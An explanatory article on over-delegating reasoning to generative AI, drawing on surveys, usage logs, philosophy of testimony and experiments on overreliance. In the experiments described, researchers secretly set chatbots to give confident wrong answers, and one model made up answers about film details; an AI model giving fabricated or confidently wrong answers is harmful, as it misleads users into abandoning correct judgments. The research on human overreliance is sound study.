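# Over-delegation of reasoning to generative AI: when accepting a machine's synthesis replaces understanding

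## What does it mean to hand reasoning over to a machine?

Generative AI systems, such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text in reply to a written request. Many people now use them not only to look things up but also to collect material on a question, weigh it and write a conclusion. Psychologists, education researchers and philosophers study what happens to people who habitually adopt these conclusions. Their main worry is over-delegation, in which a person accepts a machine's answer instead of doing the work that would have led them to understand the question. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and experiments have produced conflicting results.

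Suppose a junior analyst at a health insurer has to say whether an injection for knee pain works. Without AI, she searches for studies and finds five. In three, the patients improved; in the other two, they did no better than patients who got a dummy injection. She could go with the majority, but the conflict bothers her, so she reads the methods. Two of the favourable studies had no comparison group: doctors injected people and asked them some weeks later how they felt. Knee pain comes and goes, and people see a doctor when it is at its worst, so many of them would have felt better anyway. The two unfavourable studies were large trials that randomly assigned patients to get the drug or salt water. She gives these more weight and drafts the conclusion that the injection does nothing. Then she checks it against the study that fits it worst, the third favourable one, which also used a dummy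 injection. Its patients were young people with fresh sports injuries, whereas everyone in the two unfavourable trials had had arthritis for years. So she narrows her conclusion to say that the injection does not help long-standing arthritis but, based on a single trial, may help recent injuries.

If she asks a chatbot instead, she gets one well-written paragraph saying that the evidence is mixed, that the better trials show no benefit in chronic arthritis, and that there may be some benefit after a recent injury. She would have reached the same conclusion herself. But she has only had to read it, without searching for the studies, asking why they disagree or deciding which designs deserve trust, and she has no particular reason to look for the awkward case. A week later her manager sends a sixth study, in which arthritis patients improved after the injection but there was no comparison group,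 and asks whether it changes anything. If she had done the work, she could answer at once, because she would have seen the same flaw in two of the other studies. With only the paragraph, she may well have to ask the chatbot again. A longer answer that set out the reasons would help her, but only experiments can settle how far reading reasons can replace finding them.

Several overlapping terms describe what she did. The broadest is cognitive offloading, using something outside the head, such as a list, a calculator or a chatbot, to reduce mental work. Delegation is handing a piece of reasoning to a machine and using what it returns. A shopping list is offloading without delegation, since the list does none of the reasoning. The analyst received a synthesis, an AI-written answer that merges many sources or steps of reasoning into one finished text. Steven Shaw of the Wharton School defines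 offloading more narrowly. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), he equates it with "strategic delegation", deliberately handing over particular tasks, and contrasts it with cognitive surrender, his and Gideon Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

People have long offloaded mental work onto tools, and have long worried about doing so. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objects to the new invention of writing because people who rely on it will stop exercising their memory and will seem wise without being so. The modern counterpart is the "Google effect", which Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner described in 2011 after four experiments. People who expected a computer to keep a trivia statement remembered it less well, and they were better at recalling where they had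 saved a statement than what it said. In another of the experiments, difficult questions slowed people's responses to computer-related words, as if being stuck had made them think of the internet. A team under Colin Camerer could not reproduce that last result in 2018, and a 2020 attempt that followed the original researchers' advice on method also found no conclusive evidence for it. The memory result has held up better, though Schooler and Storm obtained it only when participants had already seen that saved information stayed available. In all these cases, people offloaded storage. A reader or a search-engine user still had to compare the texts and judge between them, whereas in a machine's synthesis that work has already been done.

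### When delegation becomes over-delegation

Delegating reasoning to a machine becomes over-delegation when it removes the work that would have given a person an understanding they still need.

The analyst needs her own understanding if she has to judge whether the paragraph is right, explain it to a doctor who disagrees, answer for it when the insurer refuses a claim, or deal with the sixth study. She often cannot tell when she types the question whether she will have to do any of this.

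Whether she lost anything by handing over the reasoning depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she would have skimmed five abstracts and counted how many supported each side, she lost very little by using the chatbot, and may even have learned something from its paragraph. If she had asked only for a list of studies and then read them, she would have handed over the search but still weighed the evidence herself. A reviewer with twenty years of practice might have worked out the same answer long ago and want the paragraph only to save typing. The same request can therefore be over-delegation for one person and a sensible use of time for another, and nobody can tell which from the request alone.

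Delegation can also be harmless when the person learns nothing. A tourist in Lisbon for a weekend asks a chatbot to combine the tram timetable, the museum opening hours and three travel guides into a plan for Saturday, and follows it. She learns nothing about the tram network, but it does not matter. A mistake would have wasted half an hour, she would have noticed it at once, and nobody will ask her to plan another Saturday there. For someone training to drive an ambulance in Lisbon, the same ignorance would be a serious gap. Nave concedes something similar in The Capitol Forum's transcript, saying that most of us no longer wash clothes by hand or find our way without a phone, and that where an AI is right it makes sense to go along with it. Nave worries that the capacity to judge and think deeply, which people still need whatever their job, could weaken just as gradually.

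### Telling performance from learning

The analyst's memo might be excellent while she herself is no better at reading trials than she was last month. Psychologists therefore separate performance, how well a task goes now, from learning, the ability that remains later and carries over to new tasks. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, puts the distinction into a simple notation. Y is the immediate output, here the memo. K₀ is what the person can do without the tool at the start, K₁ is what she can do without it after a period of use, and the change in her ability is

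ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

Researchers measure K by testing people without AI, ideally after a delay and on unfamiliar problems. The analyst, for example, might be given five conflicting studies of a different treatment a month later, with no chatbot. Y can rise while ΔK stays at zero or turns negative, and people who struggle during practice sometimes learn a good deal. Since most people improve somewhat with any practice, ΔK for AI users needs to be compared with ΔK for a similar group who worked without AI, because the AI users may have learned something but less than they would have without it.

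In almost any experiment on the subject, researchers can randomly assign people to get full answers, hints or nothing, but they cannot control what people then do with the help. One student may read hints passively while another analyses a full answer line by line. Fan distinguishes the assigned condition from the realised allocation of cognitive work, and finds that none of the studies in the review randomised the allocation. The idea that what matters is who does the thinking fits the evidence well, but so far it rests partly on comparing people who chose to use AI in different ways, and those people may have differed to begin with.

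The usual explanation for why it matters who does the thinking, even when the answer is the same, is what Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call desirable difficulties. These are conditions that make practice harder but often make the learning last longer, such as recalling something instead of rereading it, or finding and correcting one's own errors. On this account, the struggle helps form the ability, so a tool that removes it also removes some of the learning. Not every difficulty helps, however. An analyst who spends an hour trying to get past a journal's paywall learns nothing about medicine from it. Her search was perhaps mostly this kind of difficulty, while asking why the studies disagreed was the part worth keeping, but that is a guess about one example.

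Experiments in this field usually report their results as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the average scores of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which is the usual spread of scores around the average:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation.

If students who used AI average 55 on a test, students who did not average 60, and the standard deviation is 10 points, then d is −0.5. With bell-shaped scores, the average AI user scores at about the 31st percentile of the other group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large. Some papers report g, which is d corrected for small samples, or give the difference in standard deviations ("SD"). Readers can use d to compare tests with different scales, but it depends on who took part. In a class with a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same five-point gap would give a d of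 −1. Equal effect sizes from a selective university and a mixed high school can therefore reflect different losses.

### How common the practice is

Nobody has counted how often people over-delegate. The available data come from surveys of who uses AI and from AI companies' analyses of their own users' conversations.

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily, according to Gallup's workplace tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*. In February the figures had been 50%, 28% and 13%, as Kemp reported in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. Daily use is far higher in technology (44%) and finance (29%) than in most other industries. These figures count any use, including small tasks such as fixing the tone of an email. The closest figure for synthesis is from a 2025 Gallup survey, in which about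 four in ten of those who used AI at work used it to consolidate information or data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). More recently, frequent users told Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in mental effort, according to Kemp (2026) in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. They may be doing the thinking at another point in the working day, or searching and writing may never have felt like much effort.

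A well-known but now dated figure for students comes from 2025, when Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed 574,740 student conversations. About 47% were "direct", which Fan describes as the student giving an instruction, taking the output and engaging very little. Students also handed over creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%) far more than simpler mental work such as remembering. The sample covered 18 days and overrepresented computer science students. The Decoder noted that they made up 38.6% of the users, against 5.4% of students in the United States. The "direct" label also doesn't show how the student used the output. A student who asks for a worked solution to check against her own looks much the same in the log as one who copies it out.

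Newer data give a more varied picture. In its March *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% of conversations on Claude's website in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newcomers to hand over a whole task in one instruction, although those who disliked the tool had presumably left by then. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what people took away from them. Coursework ended in a document or report 21% of the time and in an explanation 20% of the time. The product also seems to matter. When people produced a blog post or article in the ordinary chat products, the median conversation ran to 13 rounds, while in Claude Code, which can carry out longer jobs by itself, the median was a single prompt.

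*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January. In the 12.3% that produced a finished piece of work, such as a document or an app, users gave more detailed instructions than in other conversations, but they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question the reasoning (3.1 points). These gaps are modest, and the chats don't show whether a user later ran the code or showed the draft to a colleague. The sample also excluded people who ask one question, take the answer and leave, the group most relevant to over-delegation. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 1,819 academic scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests to ChatGPT, and did so more often when the request called for more expertise. The other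 two thirds were not necessarily accepted blindly, because a scientist can often see at a glance whether an answer will do.

For its June report, Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. Of these, 68% said they learn more with AI, and people who mostly handed over whole tasks said so about as often as everyone else, which runs against the worry. But they took no unassisted test, and Anthropic concedes that a person's skills can erode while that person reports learning more. Usage logs record Y across millions of conversations, while the experiments that measure ΔK have seldom had more than about a thousand participants. For general-purpose chatbots, Fan found no study that combines the two at any meaningful scale.

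## Can understanding be passed on by being told?

The chatbot's paragraph about knee injections gave the analyst a correct conclusion and an outline of the reasons, but perhaps not enough to judge a sixth study. Philosophers were arguing about cases like hers long before chatbots existed. They call learning something by being told it "testimony", and they disagree about whether it can give people understanding or only facts.

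A child in Berlin knows that July is warmer than January. An older child may also know that this is because the Earth's axis is tilted. But to understand the seasons, she has to see how a tilted axis could make July warm. The axis tilts about 23 degrees from upright and keeps pointing in the same direction as the Earth travels round the Sun, so the northern hemisphere leans towards the Sun in June and away from it in December. In June the Sun therefore climbs higher over Berlin, its light spreads over less ground, and the days are longer. Someone who sees this can work out for herself that Sydney has its summer in December.

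Philosophers often start from the everyday idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts connect, as Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine understanding*. James Woodward makes this idea more precise by saying that a person who sees the connections can answer questions about what would happen if things were different.

In a well-known example from Duncan Pritchard, a father whose house has burned down tells his young son that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, but he trusts his father, and his father is right. He therefore seems to know why the house burned down, though few people would say that he understands why.

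### Abilities, or simply more knowledge?

According to Alison Hills, the boy lacks a set of abilities. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and *Understanding Why* (2016), she argues that people who understand why something is so can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reason and work back from the conclusion to the reason. They can also do both in similar cases. If the father and son hear that a neighbour's cables are frayed, the father will realise that the neighbour's house could burn down too, but his son won't.

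If understanding consists of abilities, telling might fail to pass it on. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, compares understanding to taking a penalty kick. A coach can explain and even demonstrate the kick, and a player can believe every word, but the player will not learn to score while sitting on the bench.

Other philosophers think that understanding is just knowledge. Sliwa (2014), in *Understanding and Knowing*, argues that people understand why something happened exactly when they know why it happened. She replies to Pritchard that the father and son know different things. The father already knew that frayed cables give off sparks, that some people burn down their houses for the insurance money and that others fall asleep holding a cigarette. When he learns that the wiring caused the fire, he can rule out the fraud and the cigarette, and he can go on to wonder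 whether a fuse or the insulation was at fault. The boy can rule out much less. For all he knows, the television exploded. So the father understands the fire better because he knows more about it. And if the boy has no idea what wiring is, Sliwa denies that he knows why the house burned down, since he knows only that the cause was something grown-ups call "faulty wiring".

These accounts differ about someone who reads a correct AI summary. On Hills's account, the analyst may know why the injections fail in arthritis and still not understand it, and her answer about the sixth study would be good evidence of whether she does. On Sliwa's, she understands something as soon as she takes in the paragraph, and how much depends on what she already knew. A knee surgeon who learns that the better trials showed no benefit can rule out a good deal. A reader who has never heard of a comparison group learns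 little more than that the injections mostly don't work. Both philosophers would therefore expect a beginner to get the least out of the same paragraph.

They would disagree more about how to help her. If understanding is knowledge, a longer summary that filled in the background would deepen hers directly. If it is a set of abilities, extra text helps only if she becomes able to do something with it, and she may need practice more. Hills's account is closer to what a good examiner looks for. But in a later paper about ethics, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Sliwa objects that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the understanding people gain from first-hand experience.

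Hills and Sliwa also disagree about luck, which matters when a source is often wrong. Hills imagines a school whose history books are wildly inaccurate, except for one copy. The pupil who happens to get that copy reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks that the pupil understands why Stalin was evil but does not know why, because she could so easily have picked up a different book. The same would go for someone who thinks through a correct answer from an unreliable chatbot. Sliwa replies that it sounds contradictory to say that a doctor understands why a drug works but doesn't know why it works. She compares such cases to a detective who notices the decisive clue only because a spider walks over it, but who still comes to know who did it. The comparison fits less well for someone who reads only a chatbot's bare summary, because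 the detective can see the clue for herself, while the reader has little to go on except the chatbot's word.

### The argument from testimony

The case against learning by being told can be set out in three lines:

1. To understand why something is so, a person has to grasp how the reasons support the conclusion.
2. A person can hear the conclusion and the reasons from someone else, and believe all of it, without grasping how the reasons support the conclusion.
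3. So accepting a synthesis does not by itself give a person understanding.

Few philosophers would reject outright the requirement to grasp the connection. Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, report that virtually all of them accept that someone can have an accurate explanation without understanding it, for example by memorising it. It is harder to say what grasping is. Sliwa complains that her opponents rely on the word without explaining it well, and Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, argues that grasping is a way of knowing. But the argument still works if "grasp" means "know", since people can also fail to know how the reasons support the conclusion. Sliwa and Riaz could then ask why a summary shouldn't tell them that too.

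Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* suggests why being told something might not be enough to understand it. The Tortoise accepts two premises but will not draw the conclusion that plainly follows from them. Achilles asks it to accept one more statement, that if the premises are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees to that too but still won't draw the conclusion, so Achilles adds another statement, and they could go on like this forever. At some point the Tortoise has to draw the conclusion itself, however many statements Achilles adds.

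Real readers take small steps in reasoning all the time without noticing, which is why telling often works. A teacher who says that the Sun is higher in June, so its light is more concentrated, can rely on most teenagers to see how the second follows from the first, but she can rely less on six-year-olds to do so. Whether readers understand an explanation seems to depend on whether they can already take the steps it leaves out.

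This helps answer the objection that good teachers convey understanding by telling people things. Sliwa points out that people get much of their understanding of the world from lectures, textbooks and expert advice. A defender of the argument can reply that good teachers also ask questions, notice where a pupil has gone wrong and set problems. Boyd (2020), in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, draws a related distinction between deferring to a speaker and cooperating with one, and argues that people can gain moral understanding by cooperating. Some people do come to understand a subject just by reading a textbook chapter, with nobody to question them, but this is compatible with the argument, which concludes only that acceptance is not enough. Malfatti contrasts understanding with ordinary knowledge. If a history teacher knows a date and tells it to a pupil who has good reason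 to trust her, the pupil normally comes to know it too. No such rule holds for understanding, because a willing listener can fail to understand even an expert's clearest explanation.

Understanding also comes in degrees, so the argument is too crude in assuming that a person either has it or lacks it. The analyst with the paragraph understands more than a colleague who has heard only that the injections don't work. People also don't need to understand a subject completely. A student can understand the seasons without knowing why the Earth's axis is tilted, and people often sensibly rely on experts whose reasons they can't follow. A better conclusion is that accepting a synthesis can leave people with less understanding than they need.

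The comparison with the penalty kick fails for readers who work through an explanation, because someone who follows a proof line by line is already reasoning, while a player on the bench isn't kicking a ball. A reader can stop after learning that the Earth's axis leans, predict what follows and check whether she was right, or draw the Earth at four points on its orbit. With a chatbot, she can also say which step she didn't follow. So the argument gives no reason to avoid AI explanations. Accepting a correct answer doesn't destroy understanding she already had, and it may give her something to work back from, like the solutions at the end of a maths book. The danger is that she stops there, perhaps because a clear explanation makes her feel she understands when she doesn't.

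All this applies equally to a lecture, an encyclopedia article and an AI synthesis. It also fits both Hills's and Sliwa's accounts, once each allows for what the listener contributes. In *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, Croce (2020) advises moral philosophers to stop defending their favourite account of understanding by arguing over whether understanding can be transmitted. That seems good advice outside ethics too.

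### Does the source have to understand?

Unlike a lecturer, a chatbot may understand nothing itself, which raises the question of how it could give anyone else understanding. Baggio (2025), in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, states the principle behind this worry: if someone comes to understand a phenomenon solely from what a source tells them, then the source must understand it too. Philosophers use the term "counter-closure" for principles like this one, which work backwards from what a person ends up with to what must have been there at the start.

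Baggio thinks that they fail, and begins with an example of ordinary reasoning. A man has a meeting at seven in the evening. His watch shows 2:58, and he concludes that he isn't late. In fact it is 2:57. His belief about the time is false, so it isn't knowledge, yet he knows that he isn't late.

Malfatti's counterexample for understanding is Lilith, a science teacher who privately denies that human activity is warming the planet. When her school asks her to teach the subject, she reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and presents them accurately, because she thinks she has a duty to teach what most scientists believe. Malfatti argues that Lilith understands the theory, because she knows what it claims and how the claims depend on one another, and can use it to reason and make predictions. But she does not understand the warming itself, since she thinks the theory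 is wrong. Her pupils, who believe her, can come to understand the warming. On this view, a source can pass on understanding of a phenomenon that it does not itself understand, as long as it understands the theory.

Baggio extends the point to AI with an imaginary program called HealthBot-X. A man has had muscle weakness, pain and bouts of paralysis for more than five years, and no doctor can explain it. His partner enters his symptoms and scans, and the program suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, along with an antibody test to confirm it. The doctors review its reasoning, accept it and confirm the diagnosis. HealthBot-X has no beliefs about medicine, but Baggio argues that it is in the same position as Lilith, because only a source's competence at its job matters, not any beliefs it may have.

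The cases are less alike than this suggests. Malfatti's argument relies on Lilith understanding the theory, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that doesn't understand even that. The doctors brought years of training to the program's suggestion, so it is doubtful that they gained their understanding solely from what it told them. Baggio considers the objection that the antibody test was the real source, but replies, following the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, that we would happily give the program credit if it had beliefs, so withholding credit because it has none begs the question.

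But the principle could be true and still rule out little, because it covers only understanding that comes "solely" from a source. If Sliwa is right, what people understand after hearing an explanation always depends on what they knew before. If Hills is right, it depends on abilities that they have to exercise themselves. Either way, hardly anyone gets understanding solely from a source, so a chatbot that understands nothing could still help people to understand, as a printed diagram does.

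An accurate chatbot might still be a bad teacher. In *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, Malfatti (2025) asks whether ChatGPT could be a good one. She assumes that understanding depends on how well a person's beliefs fit together. If it meant only knowing an explanation, she says, an accurate chatbot would trivially be a good teacher. On her view, though, a teacher has to work with what the pupil already thinks. This takes what Malfatti calls epistemic empathy, the ability to see a question from the pupil's position. The teacher also needs epistemic care, which means valuing the pupil's intellectual good and acting on it, sometimes against the pupil's wishes.

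To test for empathy, Malfatti told ChatGPT 4.0 that she had seen wild flamingos at Lake Constance and added, "Weird, right?" She hadn't asked for an explanation, but the chatbot said the birds might have strayed while migrating, escaped from captivity or been released on purpose, and it suggested whom to contact. When she asked how to explain the flamingos to a four-year-old, it compared them to travellers. To test for care, she wrote that the Earth is flat and asked for help convincing her friends. It listed arguments flat-Earthers use but warned her that the evidence does not support them. Malfatti concludes that ChatGPT sometimes behaves just as an empathetic and caring teacher would, although she thinks a program that predicts text can never really care about anyone.

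These were a handful of prompts to a model that is now long out of date, and Malfatti judged the replies herself without testing whether anyone learned from them. The prompts covered correcting a false belief but not refusing a shortcut, which is the kind of care that matters most for over-delegation. In one of her examples, a pupil memorises isolated facts because he only wants to be the star of trivia night at the pub. She suggests that a caring teacher might set exams that nobody could pass without understanding the subject. The corresponding test for a chatbot would be a student who wants a finished essay but would learn more without one.

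### Practical understanding

Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, is more hopeful about AI, though for a different kind of understanding. Someone has pragmatic, or practical, understanding of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it reliably for their own ends and deserve credit for gaining those skills. Stuart separates skills from mere abilities. Seeing an X-ray is an ability most people have, while finding a tumour in it is a skill that a radiologist has learned. On this account, hearing a correct explanation is not enough for understanding, because people also need the skill of seeing how it explains the thing in question and drawing new conclusions from it.

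Stuart holds that current AI systems lack practical understanding because they can't be responsible for what they do. Most philosophers of AI hold this view, and Stuart adopts it without arguing for it in detail. But people who use AI can gain practical understanding. Scientists who learn to build and use an AI model of a natural system become skilled with the model and, through it, often with the system as well. A laboratory can also work with AI as a kind of collaborator. Stuart's example is a laboratory that uses AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The laboratory has some practical understanding of how proteins fold, spread across the researchers and their instruments.

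An analyst who spends a year questioning chatbots may become very good at it, and she will deserve credit for that skill, but what she will understand better is the chatbot. Whether she also understands medical trials depends on whether she has worked with the trials themselves, such as by predicting which ones would be spoiled by a missing comparison group. If understanding can be spread across a group and its machines, her department might handle conflicting studies very well even though none of its members could do so alone. But Stuart has in mind scientists who build and test models, which is very different from pasting a paragraph into a memo.

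### The student who can recite the seasons

Suppose a student asks a chatbot why the seasons change. She gets a correct explanation and can repeat it word for word. Her teacher then asks what would happen if the Earth's axis were upright, and she has no idea. The seasons would almost disappear, because every place would have days of about twelve hours all year and the noon Sun would hardly change height. A slight variation would remain because the Earth's distance from the Sun changes by about three per cent over the year.

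On Hills's account, the student lacks one of the abilities that make up understanding, since she cannot draw a new conclusion when the reason changes. Stuart would add that she has gained no skill. Malfatti would look at what else the student believes. She may still think that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, as many people do, and have stored the new explanation alongside that belief without noticing the conflict. (The Earth is closest in early January.)

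The case is more awkward for Sliwa. The student has learned from a correct source that the lean of the axis causes the seasons. If she knows that, it is odd that she can't say what would happen without the lean. Sliwa can plausibly reply that the student knows only that a certain sentence is true, like the boy who has no idea what wiring is. But to find out whether a student knows the fact or only the sentence, a teacher would have to ask the sort of question Hills recommends, which requires the student to use what she has learned. A teacher could therefore use the same test under either account, although the two philosophers disagree about what understanding is.

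The exam would have to be carefully written. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations, while the other calculates it from Newton's laws but ignores air resistance. On a test of familiar cases, the table gets 83% right and the equation 76%, although only the equation represents how distance depends on time. The student is like the table, and on a test of standard questions she might well beat a classmate who understands the seasons but is careless with details. If the chatbot's explanation had included a sentence about an upright axis, she would have repeated that too. The teacher would then have needed a case the explanation did not cover, such as an axis that leans by only ten degrees, or one that lies almost flat, like that of Uranus.

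A single wrong answer wouldn't prove that she understands nothing, either. She may have frozen, or not known what "upright" meant. If the teacher gave her a lamp and a globe and let her tip the globe, she might work out the answer in a few minutes, helped by the explanation she had memorised.

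## Why do people accept fluent answers without checking them?

The student who memorised the explanation of the seasons could have found the gap in her understanding by asking what would happen to them if the Earth's axis were upright. People often skip such checks, even when they would take only seconds. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how often people do this, using a chatbot they had secretly set to be wrong about half the time. Their three experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at a puzzle.

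### A chatbot set to be wrong

The puzzles came from a family called the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents. Anyone who can add can check this answer and find it wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents.

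In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven such puzzles in a university laboratory. 121 people worked alone, while the other 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o, a 2024 model) on the same screen and could use it if they wanted. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation.

People with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly, including puzzles on which they never opened it. People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those working alone. Those who happened to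 be given more wrong answers were not reliably less confident than the rest.

The 79.8% overstates the harm because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, so many who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. Assuming the chatbot made no difference on puzzles where people didn't open it, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where they did. On the same assumption, its right answers raised accuracy by about 46 points.

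In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which served as the comparison, and roughly half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third experiment had 450 online participants. Some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. For the second experiment, the two AI columns cover only people who opened the chat at least twice, so those figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

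| Condition | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Time pressure didn't make people follow wrong answers more often, though hurry seems an obvious reason for not checking. They followed them 74.6% of the time without a time limit and 72.3% with one. The time limit did make it harder for people to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

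Payment and feedback helped more. People who got both rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group that got neither. But they still accepted more than half, and they scored about 19 points lower with a wrong chatbot than on the puzzle they did alone. The drop in the group that got neither was about 12 points. So payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles overall without making a wrong chatbot any less harmful, although this comparison rests on a single unaided puzzle per person. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so their separate effects are unknown.

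Across the experiments, people who said they trusted AI were more swayed by it, which both helped and hurt them. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who did well on a two-minute reasoning test, were less swayed.

### Surrender or sensible trust?

Shaw and Nave distinguish offloading from surrender by whether the person keeps thinking. They counted each among the cases where a person opened the chat and its answer was wrong. They classed following the wrong answer as surrender (73.2%) and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the wrong answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

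This count uses people's answers as evidence of how they thought, so it can misclassify them. It treats someone who checked the price of the ball, made a mistake and agreed with the chatbot as having surrendered, and it leaves out anyone who copied a right answer without reading the puzzle. Shaw also thinks one habit can turn into the other. In an interview with The Capitol Forum, he describes people who hand coding to AI, see that it goes well, and then start to rely on AI for questions where it is less dependable. That is plausible, but the experiments can't show it because each participant took part in only one short session.

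The stakes were also tiny, and the puzzles were short and designed to mislead. An analyst whose name goes on a memo has more reason to be careful, but checking her memo is much harder than checking that two prices add up to $1.10. To check a paragraph about five medical trials, she would have to read the trials. It isn't obvious whether people would check more or less outside the laboratory.

A more serious objection is that the participants may have been behaving sensibly. They had good reason to expect ChatGPT to manage simple arithmetic, and nobody warned them that this one had been tampered with. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better source can be the best thing to do. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) offers a useful standard for judging an experiment, namely how well people's reliance tracks the quality of what the AI gives them. In the third experiment, people without payment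 or feedback followed right answers only about 8 points more often than wrong ones. With payment and feedback, the gap was about 34 points. Feedback came after each answer, so it couldn't reveal whether the current suggestion was wrong. It might have made people more suspicious of every suggestion, but those with payment and feedback followed right answers slightly more often than the others did. Most likely they had started to check, which would mean that the others could have checked too but mostly didn't.

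Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out sensible trust as an explanation by using an AI that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, made up its answers. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6% and 3%. Among participants with no money at stake, those with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

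Financial incentives again helped a little. In one of the later experiments, when a right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten cents, people consulted the AI less and got 16% right instead of 11%. But they still declined only 8% of the questions, while people who faced the same payments without AI declined 41%. The pattern was similar when the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it.

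Following the AI's advice may have been reasonable, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that nobody can call it sensible delegation because the advice was so bad. The participants didn't know it was bad, and an AI that can recount a film's plot might well know the colour of a shirt. The experiment shows only that following the advice hurt their results. The more worrying result is that people with AI attempted more questions than those without it and still got fewer right. Some of them must have given up answers that they would have got right by themselves.

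The best evidence on whether people's trust in AI depends on its track record comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Psychology students answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first four discussions, the chatbot was always right for some students and always wrong for others. The researchers then tested whether it could change the student's mind in the fifth. In one experiment, students felt unsure about the fifth question and didn't learn the correct answers along the way. The chatbot that had always been wrong changed their minds 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the one that had always been right.

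In a tougher version, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer to a question that each student had answered correctly and felt very sure of (95% on average). Without feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong still talked 48% of students out of their answer, and the one that had always been right 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. When students saw the correct answer after each discussion, the figures were 21% and 67%. So people start out trusting a chatbot and trust it less only after outside evidence shows that it has been wrong. With a synthesis, such evidence often comes late or never. The analyst would learn that her paragraph about knee injections was wrong only if someone else read the trials.

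### Why a smooth explanation feels like understanding

The way the answers are written may also discourage checking. Psychologists have found that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues found that statements seem truer when people have encountered them before. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed in 1999 that people were more likely to believe a statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the colour of the print made it easy to read. The usual explanation is that readers mistake the ease of reading a sentence for a feeling that it is right. In everyday life this does little harm, since people who write clearly about a subject often know something about it, but a chatbot writes clearly whether or not its answer is right.

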